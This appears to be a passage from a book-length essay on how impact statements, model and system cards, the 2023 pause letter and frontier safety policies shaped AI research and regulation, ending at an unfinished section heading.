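In 2018 a group of computer scientists led by Brent Hecht proposed that peer reviewers should expect papers to discuss the work's bad consequences as well as its good ones. Two years later the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, adopted a similar rule, requiring every paper to include a statement of its "broader impact". The rule covered more than 9,000 submissions, according to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022).

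The organisers reasoned that machine learning was affecting more and more of people's lives, so researchers ought to consider malicious uses and failures too. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) links the wider push for such measures to growing recognition of the harm AI systems were already causing. News coverage probably contributed to that recognition, but researchers proposed the rule, wrote it and applied it to one another.

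Authors who saw no application for their work could write "not applicable" in the impact statement, and the organisers promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed researchers for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact*, and more than 75% of those who had submitted a paper believed that reviewers ignored the statements. Just under half of the authors had spent less than an hour on theirs. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, thought this response likely, because an author short of time will work on the paper instead if the statement hardly affects its chances of acceptance.

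### What the authors wrote

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. The average length was 169 words, or about seven sentences. They counted 185 papers, about 10%, as opting out. This involved judging 74 ambiguous statements, but the share would have been between 7% and 11% whatever they had decided. The differences between fields were much larger:

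| Field | Opted out | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |

A paper's subject only partly explains the length of its impact statement. A mathematician who proves a theorem about learning has less to say about its uses than someone who builds a medical tool. But statements in papers on computer vision, the field behind facial analysis, averaged 166 words, while those in papers on language averaged 223, even without the longest statement. That statement, in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, was 4,337 words long and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. The rule requiring impact statements doesn't explain much of this, since OpenAI had already published studies in 2019 of how people might misuse GPT-2.

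The statements tended to emphasize the positive. Authors used words meaning "positive" 4.6 times on average and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times, though Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021) read 300 statements more closely and found that some authors left out harms, mentioned them only briefly or said there were none. The most common concerns were bias (24% of the statements), robustness and reliability (21%), and privacy (19%).

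### What happened when the rule ended

In 2021 the organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist, which included a question about whether the paper discussed possible negative effects on society. They had surveyed authors, who wanted more guidance and more freedom in how to discuss these issues. Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit, so it competed for space with the research, although authors got one extra page for this and other new requirements.

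Liu and colleagues searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 32.9%, down from about 90% a year earlier. The search may have missed some, because the researchers checked only 12 of the 1,566 papers it excluded. All 12 were correctly excluded, but that could easily happen even if one in ten of the excluded papers did discuss impact, which would raise the share to about 40%. Either way, most authors stopped writing about impact when the requirement ended after a year.

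They then read 231 of the statements closely. Many authors placed the responsibility on malicious users, on whoever applied the method, or on future research. One paper warned that its method could help people identify minorities and discriminate against them, but said only that somebody should make sure this didn't happen. Twenty-six statements proposed a way to reduce a harm, and five described a step the authors had taken to reduce one. In one of those five, the authors had reduced the environmental impact of training by using a more efficient algorithm, which researchers want for many other reasons.

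### Whether any paper was stopped

NeurIPS also began ethics reviews in 2020. Ethics experts read papers that technical reviewers had flagged and that seemed likely to be accepted. According to the organisers' figures, published on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2021), 13 papers went to ethics review. The organisers rejected four because of ethical considerations and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as rewriting the impact statement or removing a problematic dataset. Liu and colleagues, however, write that NeurIPS couldn't reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021. Both accounts could be right if the four papers also had technical weaknesses.

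In 2021 reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 NeurIPS submissions for ethics review. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, report that the conference accepted eight papers subject to ethical conditions, and all eight eventually appeared. The organisers rejected one paper from the main programme because its authors couldn't have made the necessary changes in time. The organisers described the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive".

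Luck played a large part in which papers got an ethics review. In an experiment, two committees independently assessed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 for ethics review and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The ethics reviewers also disagreed on about a quarter of the papers that two of them read, with one seeing an ethical issue and the other seeing none.

Liu and colleagues read the 96 public ethics reviews from that year. Reviewers asked the authors to add something, usually discussion or documentation, in two thirds of them, and to remove something in only six. In one of the six, the reviewer objected to the use of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of photographs that its creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. The authors promised to replace it and explained that they had used it only because an earlier paper had.

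### The rules in 2025 and 2026

NeurIPS (2025) required the checklist but no separate section on broader impacts, and NeurIPS (2026) kept both rules. The organisers reject a paper without a checklist before anyone reviews it, but answering "no" to a question is usually not a reason for rejection. Ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases, however good the science. The conference also refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal.

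The ethics review process has become harder for outsiders to study. In 2021 the ethics reviews of all accepted papers were public, but in 2026 authors decide whether to publish the reviews of their papers, as Hyland and Moss explain in *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Ethics Reviewers* (2026).

Other conferences copied the idea. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) reports that CVPR, the main computer vision conference, adapted the NeurIPS guidelines in 2022 and "strongly encourages" authors to discuss the consequences of their work. The norm spread between conference organisers within two years, as one would expect if norms follow professional ties.

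### What authors do after a flag

The best evidence on whether ethics review changes research comes from ICLR, another large conference, which makes rejected submissions public. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) compares the original and later versions of 446 papers that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns and that were then rejected or withdrawn. In 217 cases the authors had done nothing visible about the concern, and in 153 they had mainly changed the wording. In the other 76, or 17%, they had changed their methods or procedures, for instance by removing people's identities from data, obtaining consent or adding a safety test.

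The researchers also read the full review history of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection. One of the three authors the researchers interviewed said peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers".

The 17% may overstate the influence, since some of those authors could have changed their methods for other reasons. It may also understate it, because some flags were mistaken and some authors may have abandoned their project after being flagged. At NeurIPS in 2021, when two ethics reviewers looked at the same paper, both found no issue about 35% of the time. If the same was true at ICLR, authors made real changes in roughly a quarter of the cases that needed them.

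At NeurIPS, by contrast, all eight papers accepted on ethical conditions in 2021 met them to the organisers' satisfaction. Eight is a small number, and the organisers had set conditions they thought the authors could meet. But the organisers could still refuse to publish these papers, whereas a rejected author could submit the same paper elsewhere, to reviewers who did not know about the problem.

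### Model cards

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed a different kind of document in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). In a model card, developers are meant to report error rates for separate groups of people, as the audits of facial analysis did. Gebru and another member of the team, Deborah Raji, both worked on those audits. The team hoped that buyers would compare models on fairness as well as accuracy, and that regulators would learn what to ask.

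*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the nine sections of a card. The first three identify the model, state its intended use and list the "factors", meaning the groups and conditions that might affect how well it works. The next four describe how the developer measured performance, which data it used for testing and for training, and what the results were. The eighth covers ethical questions, and the ninth gives users warnings and advice. A card for the school chatbot might state that the chatbot is meant for pupils over eleven, that the developer tested it only in English, and that it often misses slang for eating disorders. A school with many pupils who write in Spanish would then know to ask for tests in Spanish.

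Model cards were voluntary, but Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, adopted the format and hired Mitchell in 2021. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on the site. Fewer than half of the site's models had a card, though most of the heavily downloaded ones did. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often left out environmental impact, limitations and evaluation.

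*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) also found a large gap between the proposal and the cards that developers published. To address this, it presents a tool that reminds data scientists about missing sections while they are still building the model, when they can more easily act on what they notice.

Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found that adding a card was moderately associated with an increase in weekly downloads. This gives developers a selfish reason to write cards. But the models themselves did not change, so the experiment tested only how readers responded. More downloads could also mean more harm if a model is unsafe.

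### From model cards to system cards

A chatbot combines a model with filters, hidden instructions and other software, which a document about the model alone leaves out. In 2022 Meta published a "system card" explaining how Instagram ranks posts, and OpenAI published one for its image generator DALL-E 2. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 was about 60 pages long and showed harmful answers from an early version beside answers from the released version. Some later cards for frontier models are more than a hundred pages long.

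Companies still decide when to publish and what to leave out, except where the law now requires disclosure. Google, where model cards began, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's card about three weeks later. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the researchers also changed their criteria, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The 2025 AI Agent Index found that only four of the 30 agents it covered had their own system card.

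### Whether the writing changed the systems

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked outside experts to test it, then collected more training data to make the model refuse requests for help with dangerous chemicals. The tests led to this change in practice, and the system card reported it afterwards. A company may test more thoroughly when it expects to publish the results, in which case the card would have contributed to the change. Finding out would require knowing which tests OpenAI would have run if it had not expected to publish them.

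Critics say these documents turn ethics into form-filling. The impact statements support this criticism, since many authors spent under an hour on them and few changed anything. What task designers told Qian and colleagues about their content warnings also supports it, as one had added a vague warning to satisfy peer reviewers. A completed form can also do harm if it reassures people who never check what it says. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) also raises the concern that model cards may serve practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's decisions.

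Supporters can point out that these documents gave researchers a shared format and vocabulary. NeurIPS now recommends model cards as a template to researchers who submit papers, so authors and reviewers can both know what "intended use" should cover. Lawmakers can use the same material. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* matched the contents of a card to the European Union's draft AI law, including its requirement to describe a model's capabilities and limitations.

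A published figure also gives outsiders something to check, as Raji and Buolamwini did with IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women. If IBM had promised only that its software was fair, the researchers would have had no number to dispute.

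## The 2023 pause letter and the training runs that followed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, asked the largest AI developers to stop part of their work, which model cards and impact statements do not require.

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It calls on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that others can verify. FLI wanted governments to impose the pause if companies didn't agree to it quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check. FLI explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023)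 that other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue.

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, when Fortune (2023) and many other outlets reported on it. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers. Bengio's institute, Mila, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). FLI now counts 31,810 signatures.

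The letter doesn't define "more powerful". A company could measure power by test scores, the number of weights or the computation used in training, and OpenAI had kept the last two secret for GPT-4. An engineer planning a large training run at another company could not be sure whether the pause covered it.

### Why people signed

In *Why They're Worried*, an unreviewed student paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories in person. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line".

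Many signatories wanted the attention of regulators or the public. Others hoped to help the developers, whom they saw as trapped by competition. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies cover for being cautious. He believed they had slowed down as a result, but admitted that nobody could know. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that people with a chance to build artificial general intelligence would let a group of researchers get in their way.

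Struckman and Kupiec did their interviews within two months of the letter. No leading developer had agreed to pause by then, so signatories who had hoped for a pause had some reason to remember expecting less than they did. The 106 people who sent no response may also have had different expectations from those who did respond.

### What the developers trained

FLI's six months would have ended on 22 September 2023. No leading developer announced a pause.

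| Developer | 22 March to 22 September 2023 | The following six months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No successor to GPT-4 in training in April | GPT-4 Turbo released; work on GPT-5 confirmed |
| Google | PaLM 2 released; Gemini in training | Gemini released |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 released | Claude 3 released |
| Meta | Llama 2 released | Llama 3 in training |
| xAI | Company launched | Grok released |

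Google almost certainly trained a model more powerful than GPT-4 during the pause FLI had requested. It said in May that it was training Gemini, and a June update to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) noted that the new Google DeepMind team was developing the model. When Google released Gemini in December, it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. The research group Epoch AI estimates that this version took more than twice as much computation to train as GPT-4. In the week the letter became public, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a *New York Times* podcast that he didn't see how a pause could work without governments.

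OpenAI seems to have done what FLI asked, but probably for other reasons. Altman told an audience at MIT on 13 April that the company was not training a successor to GPT-4, and complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He said that an early draft of the letter had wrongly claimed OpenAI was already training GPT-5. If he was right, there was no GPT-5 training run for the letter to stop, although the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI not training GPT-5, CEO says in response to Musk ‘pause’ letter* could easily leave a reader thinking it had stopped one.

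Altman also had other reasons to wait. Meyer (2023) quoted him as saying that the era of ever-larger models was ending and that developers would improve them in other ways. In May he told the US Senate that OpenAI was short of chips. Business Insider reported that he agreed with parts of the letter and pointed out that OpenAI had studied GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it. Those six months ended before FLI published the letter. The letter may have made him slower to start the next large run, which OpenAI announced only in May 2024, but he did not say so at MIT.

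PaLM 2, Claude 2 and Llama 2 were all weaker than GPT-4, so their developers could have observed the pause without cancelling any of them. But Anthropic was already planning to go beyond GPT-4. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on an investor document in which the company described building a model ten times as capable as the best at the time.

Some signatories were developing or funding AI themselves. Musk had registered X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, before the letter came out, and he launched it publicly in July. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, released small language models within a month of signing. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded FLI with the physicist Max Tegmark, had led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Signing the letter was a poor guide to what someone would go on to build or finance. This doesn't prove bad faith, because someone can want every company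 to stop and still refuse to stop alone.

### From open letters to a British summit

The letter could also have had a slower effect, through governments. Tegmark told the *Guardian* in September 2023 that it had had more impact than he expected, and pointed to hearings in the US Senate and a planned British summit on AI safety. As president of FLI, he had an interest in saying so. The order of events fits his claim, but other developments could also explain the governments' attention. GPT-4 had just come out, ChatGPT had made millions of people aware of the technology, and Hinton left Google at the start of May to speak about its dangers.

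On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did Hinton and Bengio. The statement named no training run, test or date, so the three company heads could sign it easily. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the *New York Times* that he had kept it short so that people who disagreed about remedies could still agree on the risk.

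The British government's record links the extinction statement to the summit. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded to the statement within days, announced the summit about a week later, and quoted the statement in a speech shortly before the summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November. But he had also met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis on 24 May, and their joint announcement afterwards mentioned existential threats, so he would have heard the warning even if the Center for AI Safety had not published the statement. The evidence linking the pause letter to the summit is weaker, consisting only of its timing and Tegmark's word.

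The British government announced its plan for an AI taskforce on 13 March, before either document appeared. In April it promised the taskforce £100 million to help the country build and adopt safe AI. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth as chair, an investor who had argued in the *Financial Times* two months earlier for slowing the race to build "God-like" AI. By the autumn the taskforce was focusing on testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. The warnings therefore can't have prompted the plan, but they probably helped shift the taskforce from building AI to testing it.

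This eventually changed what engineers did. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and Anthropic let it test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing the model in June 2024. In 2025 OpenAI described fixing weaknesses that the institute had found in its safeguards. At a second summit, in Seoul, companies made commitments on written safety policies. By then more than a year had passed since the letters, and ministers, officials and company lawyers had helped decide what the tests would be.

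### The dispute over distraction

The pause letter first cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, co-written by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who also helped invent model cards. Within days of the letter's publication, Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors publicly objected to it. They argued that the Future of Life Institute was worrying about imaginary future minds while companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power.

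According to *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023), researchers on present harms complained that talk of extinction took money and regulators' attention away from people whom AI was already hurting. Researchers on extinction replied that their critics dismissed the danger without good arguments, and some denied that their own side had more resources. Both sides nevertheless wanted regulation, blamed competition between companies for many of the problems, and thought most companies did not take responsibility seriously. The signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed also showed this overlap, because many of them worried about misinformation, fraud and lost jobs.

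In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Neither the editors nor Price had measured whether concern about one kind of risk reduces concern about the other.

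In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how headlines affect people's views of AI. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Each participant saw five news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, five about its present harms, or five about its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

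The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which people thought more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they saw. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. The drop did not appear in the third and largest experiment, so it may have been chance.

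An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's announcement (2025), Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present problems. Participants in the experiments read five headlines once and could rate both dangers highly, whereas a foundation has a fixed budget and a minister has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

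Talk of extinction seems to have shaped the agenda of one summit, at Bletchley Park, but nobody has shown that it took money from work on present harms. Three of the summit's four discussions about risks dealt with misuse, unexpected advances or loss of control, and only one with AI's effects on society. The organisers said that other international bodies were already handling present harms. President Biden's executive order, which came out the same week, covered bias, fraud and privacy as well as dangerous capabilities. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. That was about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant, although Ford may have been considering the new grant before the letter came out.

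### Which warnings move people to act

Campaigners who hope to change companies through voters need to know whether voters respond to talk of extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Forcing a choice avoids a weakness of ratings, which let people call everything important.

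Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk scored lowest. According to the abstract, existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single one could affect the ranking. Mental health did badly largely because of one sentence about an AI therapist, and other wording might have changed the order. The researchers worked for organisations that campaign or advise on AI policy and were looking for messages that would mobilise people. Most already took extinction risk seriously, so they had little reason to want it to come last.

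Choosing a message in a survey is much easier than writing to a politician. The British organisation Social Change Lab set out plans for randomised experiments in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. In 2026 it reported on 3,467 British adults who had read about different harms. Environmental harm ranked first for willingness to act, and extinction again ranked last.

Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the summit, which suggests that the warnings of 2023 did not reach the British government through a mass movement. They also cite research finding that officials and organised interests mostly decide policy when the public gives an issue little priority. Sunak's meeting with three chief executives fits that description.

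### Whether warnings speed up AI

Some critics think warnings of extinction speed up AI by advertising it, as Vinsel's idea of "criti-hype" suggests. The best evidence for this comes from the founding of OpenAI. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In May he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI with others that December. The email was private until it came out years later in Musk's lawsuit against the company, so Altman did not write it to impress the public. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI and had helped DeepMind get funding. That post is weaker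 evidence, because he wrote it eight years later and was teasing an opponent.

The email shows that fear of AI helped at least one founder justify building it, but not how much later AI would have arrived otherwise. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 and was already spending heavily, and Altman gave this as his reason for wanting a rival. He may also have wanted to build AI for the money or the fame and found the danger a convenient argument.

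The evidence that the 2023 warnings attracted investment is much weaker. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made more people worry about extinction. The dates support this, since Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the pause letter. Investors could also see that ChatGPT was impressive by trying it themselves, without relying on Bengio or Musk.

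### From a pause to a ban

In October 2025 FLI made another, much shorter appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it. Earlier that year, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, had brought extinction back into the news. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) disputes each step in their reasoning, from self-improving AI to human extinction.

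The signatories were a more varied group than in 2023. They included Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak, but also Prince Harry, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and the Trump ally Steve Bannon. The Future of Life Institute lists 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as for the pause letter. The demand is harder to apply to any particular training run. In 2023 an engineer could at least compare her planned model with GPT-4, but nobody knows in advance which run would produce a superintelligence.

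No leading developer accepted the ban. On 6 November, two weeks after the statement came out, Microsoft announced a new team to work on superintelligence, which it promised to keep under human control. OpenAI published an essay the same day arguing that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. That condition applies only to deployment, whereas FLI wanted companies to meet it before building such a system.

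## Frontier safety policies: from a research group's proposal to law

The pause letter asked developers to stop for six months, whatever their models could do. Later that year, a small research group proposed a conditional version, in which a developer would write down in advance which dangerous abilities would require it to stop and which safeguards would let it continue. These documents are frontier safety policies, though companies give them different names, such as "responsible scaling policy" or "preparedness framework".

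### How such a policy works

The research group was ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. ARC Evals tested models for dangerous abilities, and now does so as an independent organisation called METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) says a developer should decide which test results would make it unsafe to continue, which protections its models need, and how and when it will run the tests. The developer should also decide what it will do if a model exceeds a limit before the protections are ready, and how outsiders can tell whether it kept its commitments.

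METR gave the example of a model that could guide someone with little training through making a biological weapon. The developer would have to stop users, including its own staff, from getting that help. It would also have to protect the weights, because a thief could run the model without any restrictions. If it couldn't stop users from getting that help, it would have to keep the model out of use, even inside the company. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models with that ability until its security improved.

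METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry. Someone who believes dangerous abilities are decades away gives up little by promising to stop when they appear. But the promise depends on tests for those abilities, and METR admitted that nobody could be sure of building tests that gave early warning without constant false alarms. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not want them to replace regulation.

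### Three companies in eight months

Anthropic (2023) announced the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its proposal, so the idea reached the company privately. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* acknowledges the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, along with emerging government proposals. Amodei also credited the Alignment Research Center in Anthropic's published remarks from the British summit that November.

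The people involved knew one another well. Christiano and Amodei had worked together on the 2017 RLHF paper. METR thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help framing the proposal. Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls developing and pitching the idea with METR in 2023.

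Researchers at the three companies had also agreed in print on part of the idea. In May 2023 Toby Shevlane and colleagues published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which proposed testing models for dangerous abilities and using the results in decisions about training and release. Its authors included Christiano, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little help beyond what a search engine could. A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse would be ASL-3 and need stricter protection.

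OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) claims that its own policy encouraged both companies to follow "within a few months". That is fair for OpenAI, which took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight. Anthropic also has an interest in claiming the credit.

British officials probably helped too. Before the summit, they asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, including their approach to "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed this and urged other developers to adopt such policies. OpenAI announced in October that it was working on one. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the next summit, in Seoul. The summits gave companies a deadline to show progress on policies whose content researchers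 had supplied.

The pause letter may have made a conditional promise more attractive. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that pause campaigners were building useful public support but had no coherent policy, whereas responsible scaling policies were a concrete first step. ARC Evals had already tested GPT-4 and Claude before the letter came out, so the letter can't have started that work, though it may have given the group a more receptive audience.

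### From Seoul to Brussels

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in Paris the following February. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. Only three had already published detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies signed later, and a later edition of the report counted twelve published policies.

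Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published a policy or a draft in February 2025. These companies had less to do with METR than Anthropic did, and the timing is good evidence that the governments' deadline prompted them to publish. But the deadline had no legal force, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had still published nothing by late 2025, including Mistral and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on devices.

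The European Union's AI Act made the practice harder to avoid by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to do this. Developers who sign the code must write a safety framework, set risk levels and explain how they decide whether to proceed. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and companies and campaigners commented. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in another way that it complies with the Act.

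### Two bills in California

California state senator Scott Wiener tried to put similar duties into law in 2024 with SB 1047, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A comparison with SB 53, his successful 2025 bill, shows that SB 1047 went well beyond requiring a written policy.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety policy | yes | yes |
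| Protection for whistleblowers | yes | yes |
| Deadline for reporting safety incidents | 72 hours | usually 15 days |
| Yearly outside audit | yes | no |
| Ability to shut the model down | yes | no |
| No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | yes | no |

Hinton, Bengio, Musk and more than a hundred employees of AI companies publicly supported SB 1047. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed it, while Anthropic asked for changes and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Several polls found that most Californians favoured the bill, though opponents objected to the wording of the questions. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

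The same day, Newsom said he would consult experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic has since recruited. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 in line with its recommendations. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

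The same senator wrote both bills and the same governor decided on them, so their different content is a plausible reason for the different outcomes. SB 1047 imposed new restrictions and failed despite famous supporters and favourable polls, while SB 53 mostly required what the leading companies already did. Karnofsky reports the same pattern from his own policy discussions, where it was much easier to require a practice that developers already followed than one that nobody did. Public argument still contributed, because the fight over SB 1047 gave Newsom more reason to convene the experts.

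Other circumstances had changed too. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and in the summer of 2025 Congress had considered stopping states from regulating AI. A company worried about many different state laws might accept a mild one in California as a model for the rest. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law.

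*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the companies' policies as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and Europe. The American laws mainly made it mandatory to have a policy and left most of its content to the developer. A developer that breaks its own policy can therefore be in more legal trouble than one that promised less. According to Karnofsky, no regulation has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

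### What graders found

According to the 2025 edition of METR's comparison of the policies, companies typically plan to test models during training, before release and afterwards. They also say they intend to explore oversight by boards or outsiders, which is a weaker promise than submitting to it. METR compares the policies' wording but does not grade them.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve policies against 65 criteria from risk management in industries where failures can kill. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best part of every existing policy would have scored only 52%. Standards from older industries may be too demanding for a field whose risks nobody has measured well, but they show how much the policies leave open. For example, a developer might promise to stop at a "high" level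 of risk without saying how it would calculate the risk.

A company may also fail to follow a good policy, or take precautions it never wrote down. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, examined what sixteen companies had disclosed about eight promises they made to the Biden administration from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. These scores depend on public evidence, so a company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would also score zero.

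Some promises are specific enough to check. In 2023 Anthropic committed to writing its ASL-4 safeguards before it reached ASL-3. It activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, but in February 2026 it still described its higher levels as largely undefined. It had revised the policy in the meantime, which let it change the promise without formally breaking the rules. Another revision, which took effect eight days before it activated ASL-3, removed sophisticated insiders from the thieves that its ASL-3 security had to stop.

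### What one policy changed

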